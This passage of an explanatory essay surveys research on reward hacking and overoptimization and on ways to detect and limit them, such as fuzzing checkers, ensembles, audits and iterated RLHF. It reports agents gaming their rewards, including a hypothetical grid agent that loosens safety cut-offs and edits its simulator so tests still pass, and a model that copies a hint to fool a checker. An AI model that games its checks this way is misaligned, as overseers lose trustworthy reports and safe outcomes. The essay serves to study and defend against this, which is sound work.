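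This makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error in those experiments depended on quality, because answers with large errors also tended to have features that make an answer worse. The heavy-tail theorem also proves only that a bad policy exists, and training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, and the true value might then grow too.

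Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. At order 2, the two heavy-tailed policies in the table would have divergences of 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so hacking more rarely no longer lowers the divergence. They prove that, for a broad family of heavy tails, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the proxy reward.

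This applies to symbolic rewards as well as learned ones. Any reward with a maximum of 1 avoids the problem, whether a rule-based checker or a network computes it. A one-line program that rewards a trading agent with its profit is exposed, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the profit would remove the tail, but the agent would then have no incentive to keep a loss from growing past the clipping limit.

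### How bad the outcome is

An abrupt failure can do less damage than a gradual one that keeps getting worse. Most of the sudden drops in this literature do little damage, such as when a simulated car waits on a ramp or someone has to restart a training run. Even catastrophic Goodhart leaves a policy about as good as it was before training.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, March 2026) presents the most developed argument that misspecified objectives lead to real disasters. Its main theorem rests on six premises.

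1. The objective is *consequentialist*, so it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. An outcome here can be an entire history of observations.
2. The designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and they don't tailor it to that environment.
3. The agent knows the environment and chooses whatever policy has the highest expected proxy reward.
4. A capable agent with goals unrelated to human preferences would do far more harm than an ignorant one. A robot with random motor commands falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world.
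5. Any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, even for a capable agent that aims for it.
6. The true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and have no connection with which outcomes are attainable.

Let $p$ be the highest chance of attaining any single outcome, averaged over possible environments. Let $V^\dagger$ be a safety threshold, and let $v$ be a value slightly above what an agent with unrelated goals would achieve. To keep expected performance above the threshold, the proxy $\hat r$ must contain at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

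$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, d(V^\dagger \,\|\, v)$$

Here $d$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$, and $d$ is large when safe outcomes are rare. The factor $1/p$ appears because any given safe outcome may be unattainable. The proxy must then have another safe outcome ranked above all the attainable bad ones, and so on for about $1/p$ fallbacks.

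With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.001$ and $p$ at one in a million, $d$ is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* discusses far larger numbers. For a coding agent in a company, describing one safe history might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of fallbacks. If the agent is capable enough, a proxy with less information than the theorem requires has an expected performance below the threshold. In the paper's example, an agent that runs an energy grid earns rewards for few outages and good simulation results. It loosens the safety cut-offs that shut down equipment, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

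### Whether the argument depends on form

The theorem is stated in bits, so it applies to programs and networks alike, though the two may contain different numbers of bits. The table-wiping program has about 120 characters, which is less than 1,000 bits. Gao's proxies learned from 90,000 comparisons, which supply at most one bit each. A learned reward can therefore contain much more information about what people want, but 90,000 bits is still far below even the modest requirement of 4 million. The argument depends on whether an objective scores outcomes or actions. Both programs and networks can do either, and an agent that learns to imitate human actions falls outside the theorem.

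A good reply to this counting is that a modern reward model starts from a language model trained on terabytes of human writing, much of it about what people like and fear. The theorem concerns the total information in the proxy, whatever its source, so the information from that text counts too. If the reply is right, a learned reward has a real advantage over a short program. But the reward model must also use this information correctly in states unlike its training data, and the evidence on extrapolation gives little assurance that it will.

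The premise of independence is the weakest. A designer who knows that one flooded kitchen is bad also knows a great deal about other flooded kitchens. A second theorem in the paper allows for this by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members are all equally good, and $p$ is then the chance of reaching a group. If "the floor is dry" were one such group, a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and the requirement in the example above would fall from 4 million bits to about 4. Marklund and his co-authors reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so grouping them would not raise $p$ much. That seems right for detailed histories of a company's software and wrong for dry floors. The central question is which of these is the better model of human values, and the theorem doesn't resolve it.

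The other premises describe a situation that designers can try to avoid. Popov's team changed the reward after seeing its robot flip the brick, so the final reward was fitted to the robot's environment. The paper accepts that continual updating could help, but leaves the conditions under which it would help to future work. It also concedes that many deployed systems are frozen after training and do not explicitly maximize anything, although they might behave as if they did.

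A third, more hopeful theorem shows that, under a mild condition on the environment, for any amount of information above zero there is a proxy and some limited degree of optimization that together do better than an ignorant policy. Like the overoptimization curve, this implies that moderate optimization can help where the maximum would do harm. The theorem does not provide a way to find the right amount, and none of the three theorems determines whether performance declines steeply or gently beyond that amount.

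### Defining a catastrophe

In November 2026 the same researchers revised their idea of what a catastrophe is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two reference points. The *baseline value* $V^\emptyset$ is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* $V^\perp$ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it is the one with the shortest description as a computer program. An agent's expected performance $V$ is *η-catastrophic*, for a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

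$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta) V^\emptyset.$$

So $\eta$ measures how much of the existing benefit the agent undoes. In the paper's grid-world example, people have already moved the world close to a state they like and would keep improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected value of 7 does harm but undoes only a tenth of the benefit, while an agent with an expected value of 3.9 undoes half.

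In a larger example, set in the building game Minecraft, a 12-character program can fill a world of a billion cells with random blocks. Such a world almost certainly contains no city and none of the giant spider-shaped buildings that the designer dreads. The orthogonal value is therefore much worse than the baseline but much better than the worst case. Marklund and colleagues want this middle position because the usual worry is about an agent that is indifferent to people, and a malicious one could do worse. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, instead reserve "catastrophe" for the worst possible performance.

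Neither reference point involves the reward that the agent trained on, so the definition applies equally to programs and networks. It also weakens the link to the theorem from March, which measured harm against what a capable agent with unrelated goals would achieve. Marklund and colleagues now call that kind of definition problematic because it assumes something about what such an agent would do. The old measure partly took for granted that misaligned optimization leads to catastrophe, which should have to be proved.

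The new definition has difficulties too. The shortest description depends on the programming language, and the researchers admit that someone could construct a language in which the ideal city is the simplest state. The definition also fails if the world is already getting worse, since the baseline could then be lower than the orthogonal value. A more practical problem is that it uses an average. In the grid world, an agent that raises the value to 9 in 90% of cases and reduces it to 0 in the rest has an expected value of 8.1. The baseline is 7.8, so deploying the agent counts as an improvement under this definition.

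## Finding and limiting each kind of failure

Designers need to find the faults in one particular objective before a policy exploits them, and to limit the damage from the faults they miss. This is a smaller problem than calculating a baseline or orthogonal value for a real kitchen or software company, which nobody can do.

### Wrong answers that a program accepts

Programmers often test software by *fuzzing*, which means running it on large numbers of generated, awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray fuzzed the checkers that supply rewards. His generator starts from tasks with known answers and produces completions that each contain a particular flaw, such as a second answer that contradicts the first. A loose checker and a strict one then judge every completion. When the loose checker accepts a completion that the strict one rejects, the designer inspects it,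 adds a check and tries new variations.

Ray planted ordinary bugs in the loose checkers. The mathematics checker, for example, accepted any response that contained the right number before its final answer. The table shows how the share of wrong completions each checker accepted fell as Ray added checks. The middle row is for commands written in JSON, a text format for structured data.

| Checker | At first | After each added check |
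|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.3% | Marked final answer: 23.3%. No contradictions: 23.3%. Tight numerical comparison: 0% |
| JSON commands | 87.4% | Right tool: 74.8%. Right values: 37.4%. No extra fields: 24.8%. No duplicates: 12.4%. Nothing around the command: 0% |
| Code | 55.0% | Ignore printed output: 26.0%. Hidden tests: 0% |

The check for contradictions removed nothing, presumably because the requirement for a marked answer had already caught those cases. The planted bugs were also very easy to exploit. A search that used only the rewards found an exploit in the mathematics checker within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100.

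Ray also tested existing software on 100 mathematics completions, of which 40 were correct and 60 wrong. The open-source checker math-verify and a checker built on the algebra library SymPy both accepted all 40 correct completions, but math-verify also accepted 10 wrong ones, while the SymPy checker accepted none. Ray describes this as a trade-off because the SymPy checker accepted 40 completions in total and math-verify accepted 50, but the SymPy checker's strictness excluded only wrong answers here. In practice, a strict checker can also reject correct answers, such as 45° when the key has π/4. A third program rejected all 80 faulty JSON commands, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A false positive rate of zero therefore means little unless we also know how many answers the checker could parse.

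A bigger limitation is that the same person wrote the generator and the strict checker. If neither accounts for some kind of wrong answer, fuzzing won't find it. Fuzzing finds places where a program departs from its specification, but a term missing from the program is usually missing from the specification too.

Programs sampled from the policy can be used to test the reward instead. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and about 105 extra tests per task from a later project. Before training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from it. A task's *leakiness* is the fraction of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. Zhang then trained the model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using either the original or the extra tests as the reward, with five runs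 for each reward.

This audit takes few resources, and it predicted on which tasks the original tests would reward programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

However, replacing the tests hardly improved the trained model. On new tasks, the policies trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 percentage points better, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points. The share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced most of the same wrong outputs. In the largest persistent group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. Zhang doesn't claim the result holds for larger models or longer runs.

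The extra tests were also imperfect. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and judged only 47.6% to be wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, including extra tests that rejected correct code, invalid test inputs and time limits. The figure was 68.8% in the first version of the review and fell as Zhang identified more of these causes.

### Which fault to repair first

People often argue for programs by saying that their faults are easier to find and repair. A designer can read the code, add a line and rerun the old cases, while retraining a network to fix one error may change its scores everywhere. Ray's experiment supports the claim about repair, since most of the added checks removed a definite group of errors. Zhang's audit makes the claim about finding faults look weaker, because establishing which disagreements were real errors took a second set of tests and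 then a review of thousands of programs.

A designer also has to decide which faults matter most. *Wrong the Same Way*, from November 2026, compared two patches to one faulty checker. A very small model, with about 100,000 parameters, answered 64 single-digit multiplication questions. The checker accepted two wrong answers to each question, one shared by all the questions and one specific to that question. The first patch removed the shared wrong answer, and the second removed all the specific ones. Each patch removed 64 errors, so an audit that counts errors would rate the two patches equally.

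After training, the model got 98.7% of the questions right with the first patch and 90.9% with the second. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew from 8 to 38 percentage points. The checker's reward ended at 97.3% or higher in every condition, so someone watching the training curves would not have seen the difference.

Most of the larger gap comes from parameters shared across questions, which let a widely accepted wrong answer reinforce itself. When a wrong answer is accepted on only one question, training on the other 63 makes it less likely whenever the model tries it on them. The researchers trained a version with separate parameters for each question, and it still had a 6-point gap because the starting model gave the two kinds of error different probabilities. This difference could account for nearly all of the 8-point gap but only a small part of the 38-point gap.

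A program is easier to repair than a model judge once someone has found the fault and decided that it matters. Whether it matters depends on which wrong answers the policy tends to give and on how many questions it gives them, so reading the code isn't enough to tell. A sensible procedure is to sample answers from the starting model, keep the wrong ones that the checker accepts, and first fix the kind that recurs on the most questions. The same procedure would work for a model judge. Nobody has tested it on a full-sized language model, where a shared error is more likely to be a style of answering than one identical string. It also misses any trick that the policy learns only during training.

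### High scores where a network is guessing

Nobody can read a reward network line by line, but a designer can train several and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model on the same comparisons and changed only the random seed. They combined the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in three ways:

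$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{penalized}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(R_i)$$

The second and third are pessimistic because they give a lower score when the copies disagree. The following invented example uses $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
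|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Strange | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |

A policy trained on the mean would prefer the strange answer because one network badly overrates it. Either pessimistic score prevents this.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In one condition, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never declined under either pessimistic score, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model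 needed a penalty 20 times as strong to stop it, which greatly reduced performance.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make. Suppose each network's error consists of a shared part of size 1 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. One network's typical error is then $\sqrt{1 + 1} = 1.41$, and the average of five has a typical error of $\sqrt{1 + 1/5} = 1.10$. Adding more networks can't bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies. As the ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one suited to the average reward, which includes any bias the members share.

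Taking the lowest score doesn't help either if every member overrates the same answer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalized better when their members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Coste's ensemble members all came from one pretrained model, which takes much less compute but probably left them with more errors in common. Pessimism also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar outcomes even when they are good, as it did in inverse reward design.

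### Comparisons that the policy has left behind

Another approach is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole training process four times. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

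Overoptimization shrank from round to round. For most versions of the method, the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each policy from the original model also made a large difference. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had overoptimized early on.

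Because new labels are expensive, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reused the old ones. They retrained the reward model on the original comparisons but gave more weight to pairs that the current policy $\pi$ would be likely to produce. If the starting policy $\pi_1$ wrote the answers $a$ and $b$, the weight of that pair is

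$$w = \frac{\pi(a)\,\pi(b)}{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_1(b)}.$$

If $a$ has become three times as likely and $b$ half as likely, the pair gets a weight of $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. On a summarization task, summaries from a model trained the ordinary way won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries, while those from a model trained with three rounds of this method won 73.6%.

Reweighting may account for little of the improvement. Raw weights vary enormously for long texts, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a trillion times more likely then counts at most 3% more. They also changed the KL penalty so that in each round it measured distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a set of single runs, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.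 Reweighting also can't supply missing comparisons, so it doesn't help if no clip shows ten useless strokes of the cloth.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also avoids new labels. Its reward model receives the policy's internal activations as an extra input, and its last layers are updated after every training step. This raised the win rate on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. However, the updates rely on the reward model's own scores, with the highest-scoring answer in each group treated as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If the highest-scoring answer is a hack, the update trains the reward model to favour it even more.

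### States that no policy has visited yet

Retraining corrects an error only after the policy has started to exploit it, which is too late if the error involves driving off a bridge. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead asked about behaviour that had not happened. Their system first learns a model of the environment, typically from random actions. It then uses the model to construct four kinds of imaginary behaviour:

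- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may turn out to be a hack
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
- behaviour as different as possible from anything already labelled

A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the system retrains the reward models, and the cycle repeats. The agent acts in the real environment only afterwards.

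In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal in the lower left and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started near the goal in training and near the trap in the final test. At first, the reward model predicted high reward for moving up and to the right, even beyond the goal. The queries with the highest predicted reward were therefore in the upper right corner, and the user's labels corrected the mistake. The final reward model detected every unsafe state. Two baselines whose queries showed only behaviour from the training environment detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

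This test was about as favourable as possible, because the researchers wrote the model of the environment by hand and a query could place the agent anywhere in the square. In a racing game with images, unrestricted queries were incomprehensible, so the researchers limited the system to behaviour that was plausible under its learned model. The users were also simulated. In the navigation task, the method did no better than asking about real behaviour when the final conditions matched those in training. In the racing game the conditions always matched, but the method still did better than the baselines, mostly because their queries lacked variety and rarely included unsafe states. The method therefore seems most useful when real behaviour in training rarely reaches the states that matter and a model can generate them.

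### Errors that the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026) proves that a designer can't, in general, detect hacking from the training data alone, for instance from a sudden jump in reward. This holds whether the checker is a program or a network. Training depends only on the checker's verdict, so when the checker accepts an answer, the rewards, the updates and the policy's later answers are exactly the same whether that answer is right or wrong. A monitor that has only this data must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases. Knowledge about the task can overcome this limit, as when Helff's renamed trains exposed lists presented as rules.

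The paper's remedy is to *audit* some of the accepted answers, which means finding out whether they are really correct. Let $g$ be the direction in parameter space that raises acceptance fastest, which is the direction of ordinary training. Let $h$ be the direction that raises the probability of the audited errors. The method adds this correction to each update:

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

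The first term pushes the policy away from the audited errors. The second removes the part of that push that would change how fast acceptance rises. An accepted answer is either right or wrong, so if acceptance rises as before and errors become less likely, right answers must become more likely. The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer.

The researchers tested the correction on a language model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so the model could hack the checker by copying the hint. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter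 of them raised it to 95.2%.

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was probably enough because there was essentially one hack, so correcting the copies the auditor saw also discouraged the ones it didn't see. I expect partial audits to work less well against errors as varied as Zhang's 55 programs. Auditing a quarter also takes many labels. Egashira's training runs produced 256 answers per step for up to 500 steps, so it could take up to 32,000 judgements.

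Smaller audits can still detect a hack once it is common. A random audit of 100 accepted answers has about a 10% chance of including a hack if one in a thousand is a hack, and will almost certainly include several if one in ten is. But auditing accepted answers never uncovers right answers that the objective rejected, so finding these false negatives requires sampling the rejected answers too.

### Shifts that remain uncovered

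The table applies each method to the three kinds of shift distinguished at the beginning.

| Method | New environment | Policy moves towards high scores | Sensors, formats or preferences change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Only if the generator includes it | Only tricks the generator includes | Formats the generator includes |
| Audit of tests with the starting model | Not covered | Only errors the model already makes | Not covered |
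| Pessimistic ensemble | If the members disagree | If the members disagree | Misses changed preferences |
| New comparisons each round | Once the policy acts there | Yes, after a delay | If labellers notice the change |
| Hypothetical queries | If the model can generate it | Often before deployment | If the model includes the change |
| Spot audits | If they continue after deployment | Once the error is common | If auditors use current standards |

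All of these methods need a person or another program that can recognize the bad outcome. For example, the overhead camera never shows the puddle on the kitchen floor, so five reward models will all rate the kitchen as fine, as will people who compare clips from that camera. An auditor would have to check the floor itself to find the puddle.

### Choosing a program, a network or both

A designer can start by asking how much worse a false positive would be than a false negative. Suppose a program accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of right ones, a model judge makes each mistake 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The last two columns give the total harm from errors on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, counting each false negative as 1.

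| Reward given when | False positives | False negatives | Cost if a false positive costs 1 | Cost if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program accepts | 1% | 14% | 15 | 34 |
| The judge accepts | 5% | 5% | 10 | 105 |
| Either accepts | 5.95% | 0.7% | 6.7 | 120 |
| Both accept | 0.05% | 18.3% | 18.4 | 19 |

If false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, the best rule is to reward an answer when either checker accepts it, as the hybrid checker did. If a false positive is 20 times as harmful as a false negative, that rule becomes the worst choice, and requiring both checkers to accept becomes the best.

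These rates describe answers from before training, and training then moves the policy towards whatever earns a reward. It therefore makes sense to treat a repeatable false positive as much more harmful than its rate on a test set implies, unless there is good evidence that the judge resists hacking. False negatives usually do less damage, as in Egashira's experiments, unless the objective rejects every right answer to some class of questions. Requiring both the rules and the judge to accept an answer would have blocked the gibberish that passed the hybrid checker, because the rules rejected it.

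For mathematics with an answer key, this favours a program that reads as many notations as possible. A judge can review the answers the program rejects, but someone should then audit those that only the judge accepts. For software that handles payments, it is better to require that both the tests and the judge accept the code, even though this slows learning.

No program can measure the quality of a summary, so the main reward has to come from a neural network, with pessimistic scoring, fresh comparisons and a limited KL budget as safeguards. A program can still cap the summary's length, which removes one known exploit but not the others.

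The kitchen robot needs both kinds of objective. A network can judge whether the table looks clean, even a walnut one if the training data are varied enough. A program can use position sensors to check that the cup is still on the table. The program should tolerate small movements of the cup, to avoid the false negatives that a stricter rule caused in the drawer experiment. Even a good combined reward only makes dangerous movements less likely during training. If the arm could injure someone, the designer should also limit its speed and force in the motor controller, where the policy can't override the limits.
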